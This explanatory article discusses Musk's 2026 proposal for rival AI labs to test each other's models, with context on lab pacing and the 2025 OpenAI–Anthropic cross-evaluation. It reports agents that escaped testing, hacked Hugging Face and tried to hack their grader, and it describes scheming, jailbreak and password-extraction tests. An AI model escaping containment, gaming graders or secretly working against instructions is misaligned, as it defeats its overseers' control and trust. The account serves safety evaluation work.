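# Elon Musk's September 2026 call for American and Chinese AI labs to test each other's models

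## What was happening in AI when Musk spoke?

In mid-September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that the leading American and Chinese AI companies test each other's models for dangers before releasing them. Musk, who heads SpaceX, spoke by video to the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast in Los Angeles from 13 to 15 September (东方财富网, *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”*, 2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, was to meet President Donald Trump in Washington the following week. Experts thought the two were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026).

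### The labs and their models

The AI industry calls companies that develop large AI models "labs", even when they employ thousands and sell subscriptions. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Musk named five American labs: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. xAI, Musk's own lab, makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google's research arm, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook.

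Musk also wanted the leading Chinese labs to take part. These include Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. The e-commerce group Alibaba develops the Qwen models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American labs mostly keep theirs closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet without getting a copy. Chinese labs more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers that define the model) anyone can download and run. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes American companies as pursuing the most capable models with the best chips and ever larger data centers, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, open models, which American companies have also adopted.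 This difference matters for testing before release because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model when someone finds a fault, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it conceals its mistakes from its user. Labs run many evaluations on their own models and sometimes let outside groups test them too, such as METR, an American non-profit.

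Two more terms often come up in arguments about American and Chinese AI: distillation and export controls. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, in order to copy its abilities. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Labs routinely do this with their own models, and the dispute is over doing it with a rival's model without permission. Export controls are the US rules that limit which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of these chips, so the rules slow Chinese labs down.

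The United States and China were already at odds over both points when Musk spoke. In July 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten the controls and said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The US government had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American systems, according to ABC News, and China had replied that the United States wanted a monopoly.

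### The American lead

American models were ahead in September 2026, and Chinese models were catching up. On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media, "We are leading China, and all others." ABC News, which quotes the post, also reports that Chinese models had made major advances despite US-led restrictions that bar China from getting the most advanced chips.

Trump and Anthropic both had reasons to describe the gap as they did. Trump was arguing against regulation, which he said could let China overtake the United States. When Anthropic warned in July that the gap was closing fast, it was asking for rules that would hold back its competitors.

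Even a lasting American lead gives limited protection, because a dangerous ability that appears first in an American model could turn up later in a freely downloadable Chinese one. Tests that covered only American labs would not detect it there.

### The summer's break-ins

Musk's proposal followed a run of incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July OpenAI disclosed the worst of these incidents, in which its agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

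Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Musk gave a harsher account at the summit. According to the partial transcript that 李 published in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he said the agents spent a week on Hugging Face and gained administrator rights on OpenAI's servers, and that OpenAI noticed only after that week. Musk competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to take his version with some care.

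Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's failure alone, and wants every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

The attack arose during OpenAI's own testing. It was a failure of ordinary containment as well as of alignment, the work of making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend.

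By early September, senior people inside the labs were saying openly that the pace was too high. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. In addition, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The newsletter thezvi reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They complained that no company or country was in a position to do so alone, and that the tools for doing it together did not exist.

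### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and builds its own successors. He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose milder words for the press. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen the posts by 10 September.

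The reply from inside Anthropic gave the story more credibility than the resignation did. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, answered within hours that Coxon was right (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

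The percentage is Hubinger's personal estimate, and his post gives no calculation for it. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, objects that when even the best-placed experts fall back on such numbers, over periods as arbitrary as the percentages, the numbers mostly harden what people already believed. That seems right about the estimate, but the objection doesn't apply to what the post says about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was in a position to know that, because it concerns his own department.

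### Amodei's essay

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his personal website. He had long warned about AI's risks, but in January he argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) therefore treats the essay as a reversal.

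Amodei gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He writes that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and he worries that within six to twelve months one could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay's case for urgency relies heavily on this forecast.

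By pacing he does not mean a halt. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access of the kind an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and he calls on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
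- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, he concedes, and would need government support. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product can easily fall foul of antitrust law.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

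Puel notes that no lab had previously committed to such measures unilaterally, and calls the measures modest. Both points are fair. Outside evaluators with an employee's access can learn a lot, but their presence alone does not slow anything.

Amodei partly agrees with the old objection to a pause, that nobody could say what the extra time was for. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But current models are worth studying, and he thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability.

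His two requests on China are in tension. He says the United States should slow China's progress, in part by keeping the restrictions on advanced chips, but he also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted by ABC News. The interest in cooperation was newer than the first request. In May, Anthropic had argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because powerful AI could serve repression on a new scale and shift the balance of power among nations.

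The two can fit together. Chip limits preserve the American lead, and American labs can slow down without China overtaking them for as long as that lead lasts. Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time, but his own company said in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly. If the lead is shorter than the time he wants, American labs cannot take that time alone and stay in front. Amodei would then need China's cooperation while asking Washington to keep China short of chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges Amodei's premise that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, arguing that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it and does not explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

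Some engineers in China worried instead about American labs. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, explained in a blog post why he kept working on systems that would soon match his own skill. He wrote that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu and the signatories of the American letter both describe a race that no one can stop by slowing down alone, and distrust between the two sides helps keep it going.

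Amodei's American rivals voiced support within hours of his essay. Musk was the quickest, writing "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, according to the Axios timeline that Mok quotes. He later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole of Amodei's plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a post that Wheatley reproduces. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed work. By Monday, Trump and Beijing had both responded less favorably.

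## What exactly did Musk propose?

Musk spoke at the summit on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) dates the remarks to Monday, and The News International's *Elon Musk's bold AI safety idea* (2026), which quotes the talk at length, went online at 2:17 a.m. Los Angeles time on the 15th. 凤凰网 gives the date as 15 September, probably because China is fifteen hours ahead of Los Angeles.

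### The remarks at the summit

Musk said that every AI company has a "test harness", a series of tests that check whether a model will help build biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. He wanted the labs to run these tests on each other's models before release, and called this "probably the best thing we can do to ensure our safety". The participants would be xAI, its four American rivals and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. International Business Times does not name the Chinese companies. Moonshot AI would be an obvious candidate, since its Kimi K3 model had impressed Musk in July.

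A developer would give its rivals early access to a new model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The rivals could test the model without getting a copy of it. If they found a danger and the developer didn't fix it, they could announce that they considered the model unsafe. Musk thought this threat would be enough, because the legal liability would be enormous. He seems to have meant that a company that released a model despite a public warning could hardly claim in court that it knew of no danger.

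Musk's proposal needs no new law, according to 东方财富网. Cooperativa's *Elon Musk propuso "inmediato" testeo mutuo de seguridad entre los gigantes* (2026) reports that he wanted the testing to start at once.

His main argument was that labs currently evaluate their own models. Under his plan they would have "competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm if they see concerns". A lab that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it and so has a reason to test it leniently, while a competitor gains from finding its faults. Musk also argued that several companies running different tests on the same model are more likely to catch a problem than one company is, which would be true even if every lab tested its own models honestly.

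Both points support outside testing in general, which independent evaluators such as METR could also do. The case for using rivals has to rest on some advantage they have over other testers. According to a summary of Musk's July interview on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, competitors know how to build these models and want to find something wrong with them.

### The July version

Musk had already proposed most of this in July, in a 90-minute interview at a Tesla factory in Texas with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The magazine recorded the interview on Monday 20 July and published it that Thursday, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after the recording, according to *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International,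 2026). So the idea of cross-lab testing did not come from that incident, although the incident had made it more topical by September.

Musk's proposal came partly from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July Hassabis had proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body", which the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), it would test models before release, at first voluntarily, and its reviews could later become binding rules. Musk endorsed the idea but wanted something that could begin sooner, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript and summary by CEOInterviews.AI.

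Musk said the "most immediate" step was for the leading labs to hold a call "once every few weeks" about safety and security. They would also get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he wanted Chinese labs to take part, and all labs to report risks to the governments in Washington and Beijing. Under his proposal, the government should act only if a lab had reported a security problem and the developer was not working to fix it. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. Asked when this should start, he said "immediately", and that even six months was a long time to wait.

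The calls would have added little for most of the American labs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that xAI is not a member. But the forum's members do not share unreleased models with each other, so early access would have been new for all of them.

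| | July interview | September summit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Leading labs, including Chinese ones | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies |
| Regular contact | A call every few weeks | None reported |
| Access before release | One or two weeks | API access "in advance", no length reported |
| Content of the tests | Any safety or security risk | Biological and nuclear weapons, deliberate deception |
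| Warnings go to | Washington and Beijing | The developer, then the public |
| Pressure on the developer | Government action as a last resort | Bad publicity and legal liability |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately, without new laws |

The main change is what happens when a developer ignores a warning. In July a government could step in, but in September Musk relied on publicity and the courts, which leaves officials even less to do. The plan now also depends on how easily people can sue an AI company. A lab that sells a model to American businesses has good reason to fear American courts, but a Chinese lab that gives its model away for download may have less to lose there. Musk didn't address this difference in his reported remarks.

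China also had a larger role in the September plan. In July, Musk wanted Chinese labs to be included. At the summit he said, "We should probably get an agreement with China", and 东方财富网 reports that he considered Chinese participation necessary for the framework to work. He did not indicate who would negotiate the agreement. The five American companies could start the next day without one, but by his own account the framework would be incomplete.

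### What both versions leave open

Musk doesn't make clear in either version which models the labs would have to share. Labs release many models, and most are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones. The closest he comes to a threshold is in 虎嗅网's summary of the July interview, which mentions new models that go beyond the current level. Somebody would still have to decide which models those are. Both versions also tie testing to release, but a check just before release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during OpenAI's internal testing.

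How much access testers would get is also unclear. A tester using an API sees a model's answers but not how the developer trained it. Musk did not say whether developers would switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Leaving them on would show testers how well the finished product behaves, while switching them off would show what the model could do for someone who got around them.

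The phrase about everyone applying "everyone else's test harness" can be read two ways. OpenAI could run its own tests on Grok, or xAI could run OpenAI's tests on Grok, in which case xAI would still be judging its own model. Musk's mention of API access suggests the first reading, but 凤凰网 reports that companies would give rivals early access to both models and testing tools.

Confidentiality matters because a week with a rival's unreleased model is commercially valuable. Musk set no rules on who at a competing lab may use the model, or what they may keep afterwards. He also named no one to settle disputes. If xAI called a Claude model unsafe and Anthropic disagreed, the September plan would leave the two companies to argue in public, and a court might decide much later. The July plan would have brought in the government at that point, although Musk had just said that officials were poorly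 placed to judge.

### How far Musk agreed with Amodei

Musk said "Dario is right" about Amodei's warning, but he didn't endorse Amodei's whole plan for slowing and regulating AI. 凤凰网 doesn't report which parts he rejected.

Both plans would have outsiders examine models. But Amodei's embedded evaluators would also follow the training, while Musk wants competitors to test the finished model over an API. Amodei's plan would also limit how fast companies may advance. International Business Times presents Musk's idea as one of several measures to pace AI development. That seems to give it too much credit, because tests that found nothing would delay a release by a week or two at most under the July terms, and training of the next model could continue in the meantime.

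### Musk on China

Musk worries much less about Chinese labs than Amodei does. In July he told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would become "the leaders at some point", and pointed to China's electricity supply and its capacity to build robots. Some officials in the Trump administration wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models. IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题，愿与OpenAI奥尔特曼“冰释前嫌”* (2026) reports that Musk opposed such a ban and thought it would barely slow China's progress.

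According to 虎嗅网, Musk treats AI capability as chips multiplied by electricity. China is short of chips, while the rest of the world is short of power and cooling. By that formula, the export controls hold China back for now, but Musk expects the effect to wear off. China's main obstacle is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines, and export rules bar it from selling them to China. Musk said that China was "closer than most people realise to solving the lithography problem". He also expects China to generate four times as much electricity as the United States, so it would lead if it had enough chips.

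This forecast explains why he wants Chinese labs in the scheme from the start. If they will catch up whatever Washington does, tests that cover only American models will miss more of the danger each year. Amodei's plan depends on the same forecast being wrong for at least a few years, because it uses the time gained from chip limits. The disagreement depends largely on when China makes a breakthrough in lithography, and The Economist's article gives no date for that.

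Musk still seems to care who wins. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by thezvi, describes him as eager to build robots, his own chip factories and data centers in space, and as convinced that China wins otherwise. He also has business in China through Tesla's Shanghai factory.

### From the pause letter to "enjoy the ride"

Musk told Minton Beddoes that he co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly on AI. In March 2023, after falling out with OpenAI, he and more than 1,100 others signed an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause in training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", the company's newest model at the time. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose biggest contributor was the Musk Foundation, according to Carrier Management (2023). Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not define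 how to measure a model's power. The 2026 plan similarly doesn't define which models it covers.

Less than four months later, in July 2023, he launched xAI. On the same day he told two members of Congress that China was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework for AI regulation". He based this on a recent trip, during which he had met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and three ministers and argued for oversight of AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Elon Musk Thinks China is Interested in an International AI Framework*, a Reuters report, includes a response from Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin, who said China was willing to increase exchanges on AI security and promote an international mechanism with "universal participation". His response was friendly but committed China to nothing, and a mechanism for all countries is very different from a few companies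 testing each other's models.

By July 2026 Musk had given up on stopping AI. He said that founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had unintentionally sped up the technology, and that since everything seemed to lead to acceleration, one could "be sad about it or join the club". In the *Elon Musk on AI* transcript, he also said that people would probably be wrong to press a "stop button" for AI if one existed, since he thought abundance for everyone was the likeliest result. His philosophy was now "enjoy the ride". He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten.

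Musk has dropped the pause but still wants to involve China. Peer review fits these views because it requires little delay. It is less clear what he thinks it would achieve in the long run, if he expects humans to lose control within a decade anyway. Tests for bioweapons and deception could still prevent a disaster before then. thezvi calls Musk's ideas "confused at best" on the larger problem of giving AI goals that turn out well for people.

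### Musk's interests

Musk has a large financial stake in the industry he wants to help police. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to a headline on the Chinese business site 每经网. SpaceX went public in June. Its value rose to $2.6 trillion within days but had fallen to $1.6 trillion by the July interview. Musk holds more than 80% of its voting shares.

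At the summit, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling the public that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. The criticism fits Anthropic, which was seeking up to $100 billion from a listing that could value it at about $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited by 凤凰网. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman had recently ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety as one reason. It certainly fits Musk, who had earlier put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. When Minton Beddoes asked him about that figure a month after SpaceX's listing, he said only that the risk was "not zero".

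xAI also stood to gain more than its rivals from a look at unreleased models. All 11 of Musk's original co-founders had left xAI by May 2026, and critics complained persistently that Grok lagged behind competing models, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, about his speech to a company that makes an AI coding tool, carries the words "Grok Is Falling Behind" in its headline. A lab in that position learns more from a leader's new model than the leader learns from Grok. This doesn't make the proposal insincere, but the leading labs had reason to ask for strict rules on what testers may keep.

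Anthropic is also a very large customer of Musk's. It agreed to pay SpaceX roughly $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its Colossus data centers, according to Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026). At the summit Musk said that Anthropic "puts more care into their safety than OpenAI". He may well be right, but he was comparing a major customer with a company he had been fighting in court. In July he had said that he and Altman would talk if they had to, and would "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world". The contract also gives him a reason to prefer testing to a slowdown, because a check before release costs SpaceX almost nothing, while a lasting limit on training could reduce demand for its computers.

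### xAI's safety record

In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. Within about two days, xAI introduced its next model, Grok 4, as the most powerful in the world. Fortune (2025) concluded that Musk, eager to catch up with OpenAI, had put speed before safety. One episode can't establish how careful a company is, but the timing supports Fortune's conclusion, since two days is very little time to find the cause and check a new model for the same fault.

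The episode is also a fair test of Musk's proposal. Rival labs checking a model for the dangers he listed at the summit, help with weapons and deliberate deception, would not have been looking for antisemitic abuse. The chatbot was already in public use when it produced the abuse, so testing before release would have been over.

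## How would rival labs test each other's models, and would it work?

Musk left most of the procedure open. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and their results suggest that rivals can find real faults. Rivals would also raise false alarms, and Musk's plan has nobody to tell those from real faults.

### One review, step by step

Suppose Google has finished a new Gemini model and wants to release it in two weeks. A review by OpenAI might go like this:

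1. **Access.** Google gives a small team at OpenAI API access to the model. The companies agree beforehand who may use the account and what OpenAI must delete afterwards.
2. **Testing.** OpenAI runs two kinds of evaluation. Capability tests measure what the model can do at its best, for example whether it can guide a novice through growing a pathogen. Propensity tests look at what it tends to do. A tester might set an impossible programming task and see whether the model admits failure or fakes a result. The tests produce thousands of answers, so another AI model usually grades them and people check a sample.
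3. **Report.** OpenAI sends Google its findings, along with the exact prompts so that Google can repeat the tests.
4. **Answer.** Google retrains the model, adds a filter against the dangerous requests, or argues that the finding is wrong. If it changes the model, OpenAI has to test again, because a repair can cause new faults.
5. **Decision.** Someone decides whether the model comes out. Under Musk's plan that is Google, which knows that OpenAI may warn the public.

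The decision is difficult because tests rarely end in a yes or no. A model may give a novice some help with a pathogen, and someone has to decide how much help is too much. Each lab sets its own thresholds, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reviewer can therefore fail a model that its developer passed, even if neither company made a mistake.

### What reviewers can learn at each level of access

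Reviewers can find more when the developer gives them more access, but that access also gives a competitor more to copy.

| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can find out | What the developer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product, through a chat window or an API | How the model treats customers, and how easily tricks get past its refusals | Early knowledge of its abilities, and answers that a rival could use for distillation |
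| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | The same, plus dangerous material such as working attack code |
| The model's internal reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering | Whether it plans to deceive, and whether it has guessed that it is in a test | The text most useful for distillation, because it lays out each step |
| The weights, meaning the trained parameters | Hidden abilities that further training brings out, and some of the model's inner workings | A complete copy |

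Testing for the dangers Musk named requires more than the first level. A reviewer checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs a version that doesn't refuse to answer. A reviewer looking for deliberate deception would like to read the model's reasoning, since an honest mistake and a lie can look the same in the answer.

A test from the 2025 exercise shows the value of seeing a model's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, a password to keep secret, then prompted it to repeat all its instructions. The model identified the prompt as a trick in its reasoning and concluded that it should return nothing, but it revealed the password anyway. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model hadn't recognized the attack. The reasoning showed that it had, so Anthropic could look for the fault elsewhere.

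A safety filter that runs outside the model and screens requests is easy to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, so the developer needs a separate version without them, which it has to guard closely. Most labs with closed models would be unwilling to share their weights.

Google DeepMind has piloted a way to test models without exposing so much, using cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In a double-blind test, the tester cannot copy the model, and the developer cannot see the questions, which it might otherwise train the model to answer. This suits fixed tests that end in a score better than open-ended probing, where a tester who notices something odd needs to read the answers and follow them up.

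### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in June and July 2025 and published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. All six were already available to the public. According to OpenAI (2025), both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API.

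OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A model should follow its developer's instructions over a user's. In one test of this, users tried to extract a secret password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user pressed them over several messages to break the developer's rules.
- **Jailbreaking.** Here testers use tricks to get past a model's trained refusals. The Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini.
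- **Hallucination.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the factual questions in these tests, and were often wrong when they did answer. o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up. The models could not look anything up on the web.
- **Scheming.** These tests look for models that secretly work against their instructions. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than without it. Average rates stayed below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test*.

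Anthropic used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of the user and willingness to help with abuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that it found no model seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with abuse more often and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. o3 did best. It behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

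That last result is encouraging for Musk's idea, since a lab that only wanted to damage a competitor would hardly have published it. But the stakes were low, because nobody was waiting for permission to release anything, and OpenAI had already replaced its models with GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The exercise gives less support to the claim that rivals find what developers miss. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI considered some of Anthropic's tests new, including scenarios about whistleblowing and a category called "Bizarre Behavior", but valued them mainly as confirmation that its models behaved well in unfamiliar situations.

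The tests themselves also had problems. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts about conflicting instructions by attacking particular OpenAI models, and then reused them on Claude. An attacker who had studied Claude might have found different weaknesses, so Claude's good score is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI made this point itself and warned against sweeping conclusions.

The automatic grader made mistakes too. In one jailbreaking test, Claude's results were about as good as o3's once OpenAI accounted for the grader's mistakes. If the test had been run before a release, an error like that could have led to a public warning about a competitor's product.

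### What the labs have tried since

Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making the arrangement formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that a deal could help OpenAI as it rethinks its approach to safety. Lawyers for both companies worked on a legally binding agreement, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

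The draft excluded unreleased models, the main thing Musk wanted tested, even though these two labs had more experience of testing each other than any others. They had reason to be careful, because Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 over violations of its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. The promise to keep no data would deal with part of the confidentiality problem that Musk left open, but it is hard to check, and reviewers who deleted every file could still remember what a rival's new model was good at.

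Anthropic has also published research that compares its models with competitors'. Participants in its fellowship program worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to write more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently from one another, as did models from the same company. If labs disagree this much about how a model should behave, a reviewer may report behavior the developer intended as a fault.

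In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on addressing AI safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). All three were among the five American labs Musk had named.

### A worked example

This rough estimate of the workload under Musk's scheme at full size rests entirely on assumed numbers. If nine labs took part, the five American ones and four Chinese ones, and each released six models a year, there would be 54 releases. If the other eight labs reviewed every model, there would be 432 reviews a year, or 48 for each lab. At two weeks per review, each lab would be working on about two reviews at any given time.

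If each of the eight reviewers has a 30% chance of catching a serious flaw, and one reviewer's success doesn't change the odds of another's, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. At least one reviewer catches it the other 94% of the time. The best argument for having many reviewers is that together they can catch most serious flaws even if each one misses most of them.

But real reviewers are not independent, because researchers move between labs, read the same papers and use many of the same public tests. Suppose instead that nobody tests for half of all serious flaws, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. A single reviewer still catches 30% overall, but eight together catch only 50%.

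| Number of reviewers | Flaws caught if reviewers are independent | Flaws caught if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

If the reviewers share blind spots, the last four add almost nothing. A ninth lab using the same tests would not help, but one outsider with a different method could. Anthropic's findings in 2025 overlapped with OpenAI's existing worries, which suggests that shared blind spots are a real concern, although the size of the effect here is invented.

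False alarms add up in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, the chance that all eight clear it is 0.95^8, or 66%, so 34% of safe models would get at least one warning. Even if all 54 models were safe, about 18 would be flagged each year.

Most warnings could then be wrong. Suppose five of the 54 models have a serious flaw. With independent reviewers, about 21 models would get a warning, and 16 or 17 of those would be safe. Developers would soon learn to ignore warnings, and so would the public, whose reaction is supposed to pressure developers.

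One remedy is to act only when at least two reviewers raise an alarm. This cuts the share of safe models flagged from 34% to 6%. However, with independent reviewers it also cuts the share of flaws caught from 94% to 74%, because it misses flaws that only one lab noticed. An arbiter could examine the evidence behind a single lab's warning, but it would need the skill to repeat the test and no stake in the result. The lack of such an arbiter is probably the biggest practical weakness of Musk's plan.

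### Delay, silence and time

A reviewer could raise a doubtful alarm just to delay a competitor, and even a few weeks matter when labs release models so often. A fixed deadline for reviews would make this harder, as would requiring a lab that issues a warning to publish a test that others can repeat, without anything that would help someone build a weapon. A lab known for false alarms would also lose credibility, and its competitors would soon be reviewing its next model.

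The same repeated contact could also make labs too lenient. Two companies that review each other every few months may tacitly agree not to embarrass each other. Such an agreement is harder to sustain among nine labs, since any one of them could report a problem, and Musk's feud with OpenAI makes it unlikely that xAI would keep quiet about ChatGPT. But all the labs want to avoid stricter regulation, and a serious public warning about one model could make it more likely for all of them.

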